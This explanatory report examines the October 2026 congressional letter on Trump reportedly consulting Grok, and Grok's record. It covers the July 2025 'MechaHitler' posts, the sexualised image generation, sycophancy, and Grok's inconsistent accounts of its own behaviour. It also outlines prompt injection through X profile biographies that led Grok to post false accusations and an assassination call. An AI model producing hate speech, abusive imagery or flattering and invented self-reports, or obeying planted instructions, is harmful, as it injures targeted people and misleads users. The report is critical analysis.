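# Grok's Record as Cited in the October 2026 Congressional Letter on Trump's Use of AI

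## What did the two congressmen write, and what prompted it?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023. Users of Musk's social network X can ask it questions there. On 28 October 2026 two Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin of Maryland and Robert Garcia of California, wrote to President Donald Trump to ask whether he had been taking advice from Grok in his official work. They also told him that the law requires him to keep a record of any such exchange. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) posted the letter on their website.

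Raskin is the ranking member of the House Judiciary Committee and Garcia of the House Oversight Committee, so each is the most senior member of the minority party on his committee. A ranking member can ask the White House for documents and briefings but can't compel an answer unless his party has the majority. They wrote six days before the midterm elections, which would decide control of the House.

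Besides selling software, Musk had a role in Trump's administration. In 2025 Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and gave Musk the job of cutting what the two men called waste, fraud and abuse in the federal bureaucracy. Musk announced at the end of May that he was leaving to return to his businesses. Reuters had already reported in April that DOGE was using Grok heavily, according to The Star's *Nearly 50 House Democrats say no to unauthorized AI in Trump administration* (2025).

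Members of Congress had complained about Grok and the government's use of AI before. In the April 2025 letter from that article, lawmakers led by Representatives Donald Beyer, Mike Levin and Melanie Stansbury warned of "serious security risks, self-dealing, and potential criminal liability" from the administration's AI tools. In July 2025, after the government technology news site FedScoop reported that coders at the General Services Administration appeared to be testing Grok, Democrats on the Oversight Committee wrote to the agency. The same month, more than a dozen lawmakers from both parties wrote to Musk about antisemitic posts by Grok, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2025). Those letters went to agencies and to the company, whereas the October 2026 letter concerned the president's own alleged use of AI.

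### Where a chatbot's answers come from

Much of the dispute is about who can change what Grok tells people, and there are several points at which someone can.

A chatbot runs on a language model, which is a very large collection of numbers. During training, a computer adjusts those numbers using an enormous amount of text until the model predicts the next word well. The company chooses the text, but nobody writes the opinions that appear in the model's answers. Those opinions come from patterns in the text, and the company may not know what they are until it tests the model.

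A freshly trained model continues whatever text it is given and makes a poor assistant. The company therefore fine-tunes it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the answers the company wants, or on pairs of answers with the better one marked. Fine-tuning can change the model's tone, its politics, and what it refuses to do.

The system prompt is a quicker tool. It is a set of plain-language instructions that the operator places ahead of every user's question, and users often never see it. An engineer can edit a sentence in it in a minute, without retraining anything, and the change applies to the next answer. But the effects are hard to foresee, and an instruction that looks harmless to its author can change the model's answers in ways he did not intend. An expert who spoke to NPR for *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) cautioned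 that models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are "still just doing the statistical trick of predicting the next word."

A chatbot with live search can fetch web pages or social media posts while it answers and add them to the text the model is reading. The answer can then cover events that happened after training ended, but it can also repeat errors from those sources.

The congressmen's concern about Musk depends on the steps other than learning from text, where the owner can intervene at any time. News coverage of Trump and Grok has tended to oversimplify the process. Tomazin (2026), in the Daily Beast article *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*, wrote that Grok's answers simply reflect its training material. If that were the full explanation, the congressmen would have little reason to worry about Musk in particular, since every large chatbot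 learns from broadly similar text.

Chatbots can also give wrong answers without anyone intervening. A hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. It happens because the model generates likely text, which may be untrue, and a false statement sounds as confident as a true one. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and a user who asks about his own legacy is likely to encounter it. Fine-tuning can encourage sycophancy because people who rate answers often prefer the ones that agree with them.

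A chatbot's maker would normally want to remove both of those defects. In owner steering, by contrast, the owner deliberately changes the chatbot to move its answers towards the owner's views or interests. Raskin and Garcia raise error and steering together, sometimes in the same phrase, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### What TIME reported

The letter takes its facts from a short passage in a long TIME profile, Cortellessa's *What Trump Has Built* (2026). The profile, published on 1 October, covers Trump's second term and draws on a 75-minute interview in the Oval Office. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) closely follows the passage about Grok.

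According to an official who was present, Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy during a December 2025 Oval Office meeting with Musk that the White House had not disclosed. One question was how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces were then firing missiles at Venezuelan boats that Trump accused of smuggling drugs. By the official's account, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and very unpopular dictator, and that many people in Venezuela would probably celebrate if he fell. In January 2026, Trump ordered the operation that captured Maduro. Celebrations followed, and TIME reported that Trump, "according to officials, came away thinking Grok was ingenious."

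Trump's question and Grok's answer both come from one unnamed official. The line about Trump's admiration comes from unnamed "officials." Nobody has published a transcript or a screenshot, so the exact wording of the question and answer is unknown. Bot Mutiny noted that TIME printed no response from the White House, Musk or xAI about the exchange. An official who was in the room is a better witness than one who heard about it later, and TIME has a reputation to lose. Still, readers can't judge the official's motive for telling the story, or how well he or she remembered a conversation from some months earlier.

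TechCrunch, the Daily Beast and the news agency AFP were all repeating TIME, so their coverage doesn't independently corroborate the story. Raskin and Garcia cite TechCrunch and TIME side by side in one footnote, but for Grok's answer and the word "ingenious" they cite only TechCrunch, which was summarising the TIME article. They also put the answer in quotation marks and introduce it with "Grok advised", which makes a journalist's paraphrase of an official's recollection look like the chatbot's own output.

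Other retellings went further than TIME's account. TechCrunch's headline said Grok had reportedly encouraged Trump to capture Maduro. Tomazin's headline said someone had talked him into a war, and her opening sentence said he had spent hours on one question, whether Venezuelans would celebrate. TIME reported that he spent hours on his presidency and legacy, with Venezuela as one subject among several. In TIME's account, Trump asked for a forecast of public reaction and got one. He may have made up his mind before he asked. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), an AFP report, says no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

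Accounts differ on where the celebrations took place. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing TIME's later coverage, says they erupted in Venezuela. The congressmen write that exiled Venezuelans in the United States were celebrating, and that the administration has been trying to deport those same people. The difference matters for judging Grok's forecast, because Trump asked how Venezuelans would react and exiles are not a typical sample of Venezuelans.

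### The three reasons in the letter

Raskin and Garcia begin by asking Trump "whether you have actually been soliciting advice" from Grok, and they cite "public reports" for the December meeting. By the second page they state as fact that "you consulted Grok—but not Congress" on Venezuela. They call the episode "deeply troubling" and give three reasons.

They start with Congress's constitutional power to declare war and Trump's attack on Venezuela without its authorisation. In place of Congress, they argue, he brought into foreign policy "a technology that is highly manipulable and demonstrably error-prone." This combines two separate complaints. If Trump needed Congress's approval, he was wrong to attack without it, whomever he consulted. If he didn't need it, asking a chatbot a question took nothing away from Congress, because presidents can take advice from anyone they like, and advice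 isn't authorisation. Using Grok raises a worry about the quality of the advice, which would remain even if Congress had voted for the raid.

The congressmen cite two military cases to support the term "error-prone." In one, an intelligence report misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo after its author relied on a chatbot. In the other, American forces struck an Iranian school, which Bloomberg attributed in part to "overreliance on artificial-intelligence technology." As the AFP report in The Korea Times notes, neither case establishes a role for Grok. Near the end of the letter, Raskin and Garcia also write of children killed on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot." They qualify this with an "if," but the Bloomberg phrase they quote refers to AI technology in general, not specifically to a chatbot.

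The congressmen next raise national security, objecting to the "unsecured use of AI chatbots" by Trump and his closest advisers. Their concern is that text typed into a commercial chatbot travels to computers run by a private company, which may store it. In December 2025, just knowing that the president was asking about Maduro's capture would have been valuable to Maduro, to foreign intelligence services and to anyone placing bets.

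The congressmen cite two cases in which people, rather than a chatbot, allegedly passed on or exploited what they knew. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shared details of impending strikes over the messaging app Signal, and prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information to bet on Maduro's removal on the prediction market Polymarket. These cases show that this administration has had trouble keeping military plans secret, which is a reason to ask about chatbots, but they do not show that anything escaped through Grok. The congressmen then turn to Musk's business interests in China, an ally of Maduro's government. This worry is more specific because it concerns the owner of the system that received the question. They cite Tesla's sales in China but offer no evidence that Musk or xAI passed anything on.

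Raskin and Garcia bring up Grok's own record only in their last reason. They warn of "malign influence from unknown and unaccountable third parties" and say there is ample evidence that designers can manipulate chatbots to suit their commercial, political or personal agendas. That description fits their examples poorly, since all of them concern Musk, one of the best-known people in the world. They cite Grok's production of sexualised images of real women and children, which they blame on a direction from Musk to his engineers, and its praise of Hitler in July 2025, which they blame on his effort to stop it giving "politically correct" answers. They then ask, in the sentence most news reports picked up, whether the president relies on a "Musk-designed, Hitler-friendly chatbot with a predilection for child pornography."

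The Hitler posts bear more directly on the congressmen's argument than the images do. If the congressmen are right about the posts, the owner altered the chatbot's politics and its answers changed for everyone, including any official using it, which is close to the danger they describe. The images may show what a company will let its product do for the sake of popularity, and a president might reasonably avoid such a company. But an image generator that undresses people in photographs is weak evidence of how the same firm's chatbot would answer a question on Venezuela.

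The congressmen also use weak evidence to show that Musk caused the Hitler posts. They quote Grok's reply to a user: "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". But Grok produces statements about itself the same way it produces any others, by predicting plausible text, and it may never have had access to information about what the engineers changed. Raskin and Garcia rely on its statement one page after calling the technology error-prone. The claim about Musk may well be true, but it needs better support.

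Garcia's committee staff gave the shortest version of the argument in a press release on 29 October. *Ranking Members … Demand White House Preserve Trump's AI Chatbot Conversations* (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2026) quotes another line from the letter, about an "unelected oligarch" who may be influencing policy "through his AI-generated alter ego". The congressmen again state this conditionally. They cite evidence that Musk was in the room while Trump used Musk's chatbot, but none that Musk had arranged its answers.

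### Who owns the president's prompts?

Raskin and Garcia's practical demand concerns chatbot records. They tell Trump that any prompts he, his staff or his advisers have submitted to chatbots in the course of official duties, and the answers, are "the sole property of the United States". They name Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as examples.

The congressmen rely on the Presidential Records Act, which Congress passed in 1978 after Richard Nixon tried to destroy records of his conduct in Watergate. Under the Act, the public owns a president's official records and the National Archives eventually takes charge of them. It covers documentary material that the president or his immediate staff create or receive in activities related to his official duties. A typed question about capturing a foreign head of state seems to fall well inside that definition. Trump's questions about his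 legacy are a less clear case, since a president can wonder about his place in history outside his official duties. The congressmen cite the statute's text but no court decision about chatbots, so they are applying an old definition to a new kind of document. Their reading is still a natural one, and it is hard to avoid if an email to an adviser on the same subject would count as a record.

The administration, however, does not accept that the Act binds the president. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Act is unconstitutional and that "the President need not further comply with its dictates." The executive branch customarily treats such opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. Assistant Attorney General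 T. Elliot Gaiser, who wrote the opinion, called the Act "untethered from any valid and identifiable legislative purpose", as quoted in Good Morning America's *DOJ, rejecting decades-old law, says Trump can keep his presidential records* (2026).

The White House Counsel then sent staff a memo about text messages. According to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026), the memo told them to keep official messages on personal devices only when those were the sole record of an official action or otherwise "unique", and it exempted anything a staff member considered office minutiae. CREW (Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington) is a watchdog group that was suing over the policy, so it had an interest in making the memo sound bad. A chatbot session on a phone is more like a text message than a filed memorandum, and under a rule of that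 kind, the person who typed it would largely decide whether to keep it.

In response to the lawsuit, federal judge John Bates granted a preliminary injunction on 20 May 2026, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. He found the Act "likely constitutional" and saw a substantial risk that the White House was not preserving records, according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026). His order required most staff of the Executive Office of the President to comply with the Act from 26 May. He wrote that the government's position would "disable Congress and future Presidents from reflecting on experience". Raskin and Garcia make a similar argument when they ask for the prompts as a lesson to later administrations.

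The government appealed, and on 16 October, twelve days before the date on the letter, its lawyers argued before the federal appeals court in Washington that papers created in the White House belong to Trump personally. NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) called this claim especially bold. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reported that the judges pressed the lawyers hard on where the president's authority over his documents would end.

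The Grok session took place during Trump's meeting with Musk in December 2025, about four months before the Justice Department changed its position and five months before the injunction. If the official's account is right, the duty to preserve the conversation began while the government was still treating the Act as valid. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone saved it then, or whether anyone felt free to delete it in April or May.

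### The request, the reply and the election

Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on 11 November to learn how Trump uses AI, what rules stop staff from entering classified information into a chatbot, how the White House keeps the records, and whether outside companies can read them. These are sensible questions, but they show how much the congressmen did not know, and they suggest that the two could not prove classified material had gone into Grok.

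In response, a White House official told Politico, which had obtained the letter first, that "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law." Kimmins (2026), in *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*, reproduced the statement and said that the Daily Beast had asked both Musk and the White House for comment; the article carried no reply from Musk. The official's statement neither confirms nor denies that Trump consulted Grok, and it covers only "required" records. Someone who accepted the Justice Department's opinion could say it in good faith while keeping very little, since on that view the Act requires nothing of the president. The injunction gives the promise some content, but only for the people it covers.

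The letter's timing invited a partisan reading. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, described the demand as a preview of the scrutiny Trump would face if Democrats won the House, and noted that Raskin and Garcia would then be in line to chair their committees. Democrats won the House on 3 November, ABC News reported in *Democrats take the House. Here's what they plan to investigate* (2026). Garcia's entire statement on the result was "Lawyer up." The House Oversight Committee Democrats published it in a press release, *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Statement After Democrats Secure Majority* (2026), with a list of what he had vowed to pursue. The list included corporate corruption, abuses by immigration agencies and the Epstein files, but not chatbot records.

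There are no known reports that the briefing took place. Until the new Congress meets in January 2027, the White House can ignore the request with little consequence. After that, Raskin and Garcia will have subpoena power, the legal authority to demand documents and testimony. The White House could still fight a subpoena in court, which can take years. But the committees could also subpoena xAI, which may have its own copy of whatever Trump typed.

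## How did Grok come to praise Hitler in July 2025?

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted a long series of antisemitic replies on X. It praised Adolf Hitler, made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the bot's text replies that evening and apologised a few days later. In the letter posted by House Judiciary Committee Democrats, Raskin and Garcia blame Musk, writing that he "tweaked Grok's algorithm" because the facts it gave conflicted with his views.

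### Musk's complaints in June

The trouble began in June 2025, when Grok told a user that the American right had committed more political violence than the left since 2016, and that the right's violence had been deadlier. NPR noted that this was true and had been since at least 2001. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media".

Musk then announced a much larger plan. *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (Ngo, 2025) reported that he wanted the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", and that xAI would then retrain the model on the corrected text. He complained that there was "far too much garbage" in any foundation model (a language model before any fine-tuning) trained on uncorrected data.

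Musk also asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for Grok's training, meaning statements that were politically incorrect but true. Czopek (2025) looked at the replies in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man, and that Covid vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is not publicly known whether xAI trained Grok on any of the replies.

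### The weekend of 4 July

On Friday 4 July, Musk posted that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users would notice a difference. Ha (2025) pointed out in *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* that Musk didn't say what had changed.

Users noticed a change in Grok's answers. When asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, Grok said yes and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. In another thread, it said that Jewish executives dominate the big Hollywood studios and that critics link this to progressive themes in films. As recently as June, according to eWeek, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic. But over the same weekend, Grok also blamed cuts by Trump and Musk for deaths in the Texas floods, so the change had not made it reliably repeat its owner's views.

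On Sunday at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time, xAI added lines to the system prompt it publishes on GitHub, a code-sharing website. According to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, they included instructions to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reported that a prompt from two months earlier had already included an instruction not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

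Grok's replies about Hollywood came before xAI published the "politically incorrect" line on GitHub, though most early coverage blamed that line for what followed. Either xAI was using the line before publishing it, or something else had already changed Grok's answers.

### Sixteen hours on X

xAI later said the decisive change went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, or 2 a.m. Eastern time on Tuesday.

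Grok's best-known posts started with a hoax. An X account in the name of Cindy Steinberg, a woman who did not exist, had called the children who died in the floods at a Christian summer camp "future fascists". Antisemites ran the account to stir up hatred of Jews, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, goes on antisemitic tirade*. When a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, it named her as Steinberg and added "every damn time" about the surname. Neo-Nazis on X use the phrase to suggest that Jews are behind whatever has gone wrong. NPR found a 2021 TikTok video that appeared to be the source of the screenshot, and the woman in it seemed to have nothing to do with the account.

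Several users asked what the remark meant. Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism", CBS News reported. Someone then asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. It also generated violent sexual fantasies about the liberal commentator Will Stancil.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *No, Grok, No* that it was a bit of a stretch, "but only a bit", to say Grok was "proclaiming itself" MechaHitler, a character in the video game Wolfenstein. A user had apparently offered Grok a choice of names, one of them a slur about Jews. Mowshowitz thought this was a feeble trick that would not have worked on any other chatbot.

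At around 6 p.m. Eastern, Grok posted that its earlier posts were an "unacceptable error" and condemned Nazism. An hour later, the account announced that xAI was removing the inappropriate posts. For a while the bot answered only with pictures, and then it stopped answering altogether.

### xAI's explanation

On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, which put much of the blame on the users prompting it. In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025), Nate Persily of Stanford Law School said that either masses of users had prodded Grok into its rants or its instructions had been flawed all along.

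xAI's fuller account, which came late on Friday 11 July, blamed the instructions too. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of it. The company said it had changed "an upstream code path", meaning software that prepares material before it reaches the language model. By mistake, the change brought back a set of deprecated instructions, ones that xAI had meant to retire. They stayed live for 16 hours. The company stressed that the fault was independent of the language model underneath.

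To find the instructions responsible, xAI's engineers ran ablations, which means removing one part of a system at a time to see whether the problem goes away, and settled on three. The first told Grok "You tell it like it is" and described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply "just like a human", be engaging, and not repeat what the post already contained.

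When a user tags Grok under a post, the software combines the standing instructions, the post and the surrounding thread into one long text, and the model writes what comes next. An instruction to match the tone is harmless under a post about baseball, but under a neo-Nazi's post it calls for more hate speech, and the instruction not to repeat what is already there pushes the model to add something new. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, so when the next person asks a question, the model has more hate speech to continue from, some of it its own. xAI said the instructions led Grok to "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings" and to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values".

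This account has some support from outside the company. Mowshowitz noted on 9 July that, by all reports so far, only the public bot had gone wrong, while people using the private Grok tab got normal answers. We would expect this pattern if the fault was in the software around the public bot. It also limits what the episode can prove about a president's use of Grok, because someone consulting it privately on 8 July would probably have seen nothing unusual. Trump's reported session in the Oval Office sounds much more like a private conversation than an exchange of public posts.

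### Where the explanation falls short

The retired lines cannot explain all of Grok's posts, because its replies about Jewish executives in Hollywood were online at least a day before the faulty code went live. Grok had already posted in May that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

xAI's explanation is also hard to check. The company had begun publishing its prompts on GitHub in May so that the public could inspect them. The programmer Simon Willison first guessed that the published "politically incorrect" line was to blame. After the apology, he searched the history of the prompts and found that the line xAI now blamed, about offending the politically correct, had never been there. Willison urged the company to make the repository update automatically whenever a prompt changed.

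Musk's view also shifted. On 12 July, just after his company said that the fault lay outside the model, he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a left-wing Grok and MechaHitler. Maginative (2025) reproduces the post, in which he says he spent several hours on the system prompt and that too much garbage was "coming in at the foundation model level".

Both statements can be true. Unfiltered internet text includes a great deal of neo-Nazi writing, and a model trained on it can imitate that writing. The instructions of 7 July made Grok likely to do so in certain threads. Removing the instructions stops the imitation, but the model is still capable of it.

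Fine-tuning is supposed to prevent such output whatever the prompt, and several observers thought this was the real failure. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, argued that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so if one did that to Grok, xAI had been much looser about safety. Mowshowitz was confident that adding the published line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have had that effect. He suspected that xAI had also been fine-tuning Grok, and he passed on a report that a larger edit two days earlier had removed warnings to be careful with X posts and search results. He was writing before xAI named the retired lines, so his doubts concern a milder instruction than the ones the company blamed, though those were only three sentences and didn't mention Jews or Hitler.

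The same week provided better evidence of how developers can use a prompt to steer a model's answers. The New York Times asked Grok a set of political questions under successive versions of its instructions, and The Decoder summarised the results. After the 6 July edit, Grok said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016, reversing the answer that had annoyed Musk in June. By 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, but it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

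A few sentences could reverse a factual answer, leave others unchanged, and in some threads help produce praise of Hitler. The reversed answer, on political violence, is more worrying for people who rely on the chatbot because, unlike the Hitler posts, it gave readers no warning that something had broken.

### Did Grok advocate a second Holocaust?

Raskin and Garcia say that Grok praised Hitler. Their claim rests mainly on one exchange, which Gizmodo's *'Round Them Up'* reproduces. After Grok named Hitler as the man for the job, a user asked what Hitler would do and why it would work. Grok's reply described rounding people up, stripping them of their rights and sending them to "camps and worse". It called this approach effective because it was total, and said half-hearted responses fail.

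Grok was answering a question about what Hitler would do, but it also recommended the method it described. Judging by the thread, the target was Jews. The New York Times, in a passage quoted in 512 Pixels' *Grok Goes Full Nazi*, worded its account carefully, writing that Grok had said a Holocaust-like response would be "effective". Gizmodo's article is inconsistent, using "endorsed another Holocaust" under the headline but the weaker "seemed to suggest" in the text.

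In other replies from the same day, however, Grok stopped short of endorsing genocide. When an account called "Aryan Awakening" invited it to endorse a "solution", Grok made a vile joke about Hitler's efficiency but said it preferred "red pills over final solutions", meaning persuasion over killing. Mowshowitz noted that Grok opposed genocide when a Jewish user asked.

"Advocated" therefore fairly describes the worst reply, but not the day as a whole. The congressmen also leave out that users were goading Grok, as NPR reported. This doesn't excuse the product, since anyone who puts a chatbot on a large social network should expect people to goad it. Microsoft learned this in 2016, when Twitter users got its chatbot Tay to praise Hitler within a day of its release. Engadget reported that some of Grok's Nazi references came without prompting, and the historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea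 that users had simply manipulated Grok, according to an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

### Did Musk cause it?

The congressmen's claim about Musk's motive is well supported. Musk complained in public about an accurate answer, promised to change Grok, and announced a change four days before the posts. The published prompt also used his phrase, "politically incorrect".

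The letter's argument is weaker where it links the posts to Musk's vow to rewrite human knowledge. He planned to do that to retrain a later model, but the posts came from Grok 3. xAI did not release Grok 4 until the evening of 9 July. The company blamed the posts on a set of instructions, not on rewritten training data.

It is also unclear who wrote those instructions or put them back into use. xAI described a mistake and named nobody. Musk's remark about spending hours on the system prompt suggests that he works on it himself, but it doesn't show that he made the change on 7 July. xAI's admission is still serious. Although the company restored the instruction by accident, somebody there had earlier written and used it, and it told Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct.

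Almost nobody thinks Musk wanted the outcome. Mowshowitz, who has a low opinion of what Musk was trying to do, agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that Musk neither intended a MechaHitler nor gained from one. This complicates Raskin and Garcia's use of the episode as proof that designers can bend a chatbot to their agendas. The episode does show a company changing its chatbot's politics within days, but the Hitler posts were a failure of that effort. Grok's reversed answer on political violence, which the congressmen don't mention, would have been better evidence for their point.

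### Grok as a witness against Musk

The congressmen's evidence that Musk caused the posts is Grok's remark about "Elon's recent tweaks". Ars Technica had reported the same claim in a headline on the day of the posts, *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*.

Within a week, Grok's posts had given several other explanations. They described the name MechaHitler as "pure satire" and the original posts as an error by "an earlier model iteration". After xAI published its findings, they attributed the incident to deprecated code. *Grok Is the Latest in a Long Line of Chatbots* (Mazurov, 2025) reported that in the days after 8 July Grok was denying that the incident had happened. Anyone who trusts the remark about Musk therefore needs a reason to distrust these other accounts.

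A chatbot can sometimes repeat its system prompt accurately, and users have exposed xAI's instructions this way. But the prompt doesn't show who edited it, why, or which line produced a particular answer. Musk had announced the improvements on X on 4 July, and the new instructions were in the news by 8 July. With access to posts on X, Grok could have put together a plausible story about "Elon's recent tweaks" from what people were saying there. If so, the congressmen are quoting X users' theory as if it were Grok's confession.

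### Repairs, and what happened later

xAI took out the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July, and said it would block hate speech before Grok posted. With the apology it announced that it had removed the deprecated code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new prompt. The revised instructions told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume bias both in the media and on X, according to The Decoder.

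The "politically incorrect" line soon returned, as The Verge reported in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says xAI deleted the line in its next round of fixes, in mid-July, but MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* says it was still in place. The two outlets may have been looking at prompts for different versions of Grok.

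xAI made those mid-July fixes because the first scandal had affected the new model's answers. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the jokes about MechaHitler and answered with that name. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and to avoid searching for them.

Grok produced antisemitic output again, though not on the scale of 8 July. In November 2025 French prosecutors widened an investigation of X after Grok repeated, in French, a Holocaust-denial claim about the gas chambers at Auschwitz. A year later, by contrast, Grok criticised Musk for being friendly with a Nazi on X, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*.

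Grok has remained vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model will read and the model follows them. Willison described one method in December 2024, which used the name and location on a user's profile, and another in February 2025, which used ordinary posts on X. In August 2026 people did it again through their profile biographies. Grok posted false accusations against Musk and a call for assassination, and then posted that a "prompt-injection glitch" was the cause, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026).

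The congressmen's phrase "unknown and unaccountable third parties" fits the people who planted those instructions much better than it fits Musk. They needed only an X account to do it, not access to xAI.

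## How did Grok come to produce sexualised images of women and children?

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Raskin and Garcia rely on an estimate that Grok made about three million sexualised pictures in eleven days, including some 23,000 of children. The congressmen use the episode as their first example of a chatbot that serves its designer's agenda.

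### A photo editor for everyone on X

xAI merged its image-editing tools into X in December 2025. Anyone with an account could then alter a picture by describing the change in words. The biggest AI companies have usually put strict limits on editing pictures of real people, according to the Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Grok also has a public account on X, which posted the altered pictures where anyone could see them, including the people in them. Some of the women were actresses or influencers, and others were ordinary users.

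One early case drew attention because of an apparent confession by Grok, which a user had asked it to write. The post on Grok's account expressed deep regret for a sexualised image of two young girls, made on 28 December, and said xAI was "reviewing" the matter. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) found no official acknowledgement from the company or from Musk. The post is no better evidence of what xAI was doing than Grok's July remark about "Elon's recent tweaks".

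On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before those posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, a fourteenfold rise. Musk's posts probably brought people to the tool, though the count can't separate their effect from that of the pictures already circulating.

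X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January. House Science Committee Democrats objected in a letter to Musk, which their *Science Democrats Slam Musk for Grok's Creation of Illicit Images* quotes: "You have now monetized this feature." On 14 January, X said it would stop all users, including paying ones, from using the account to put real people in revealing clothing.

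The Times found that the second restriction largely worked on X, but it did not cover Grok's separate app and website. xAI promised to block such images in the app only where they were illegal, and Washington Post reporters found that Americans could still make them there. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform.

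### Three million images, from a sample of 20,000

The letter's figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online abuse. Musk sued the group in 2023 over its research into hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and he appealed.

The CCDH examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced over the eleven days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Because the sample was random, the share of sexualised images in it should be close to the share among all the images.

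The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's counts. The CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images in its sample, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million total. It classed 101, or about 0.5%, as sexualised images of likely children, which scales up to 23,338 at about 231 images on X for each one sampled.

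The estimate of 3 million images is much more precise than the estimate for images of children. With those counts, the standard formula for a random sample gives a 95% margin of error of about 30,000 on the 3 million, or only about 1%. The margin for images of children is about 4,500, because that estimate depends on only 101 pictures. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

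Those margins hold only if the CCDH sorted every picture correctly. It used AI to help, and apparent age is hard to judge. If ten of the 101 were actually young-looking adults, the estimate would fall by about 2,300. It would rise by the same amount if the CCDH had missed ten children.

The CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid intended to look sexual. An image would count even if a woman had asked to see herself in a swimsuit. The CCDH did not assess whether people had consented, according to the aggregator Particle News' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. In the letter posted by House Judiciary Committee Democrats, the total comes straight after a clause about requests to "nudify" real photos, so a reader could easily assume that all of the millions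 of images were abuse of that kind, though the share that were is unknown.

For its own estimate, the Times ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find pictures with women in them and the other to judge whether a picture was sexual. Its reporters then checked a selection by eye. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, most likely showed sexualised women. This is lower than the CCDH's figure because the reporters left out men and children, covered two fewer days and chose to estimate conservatively.

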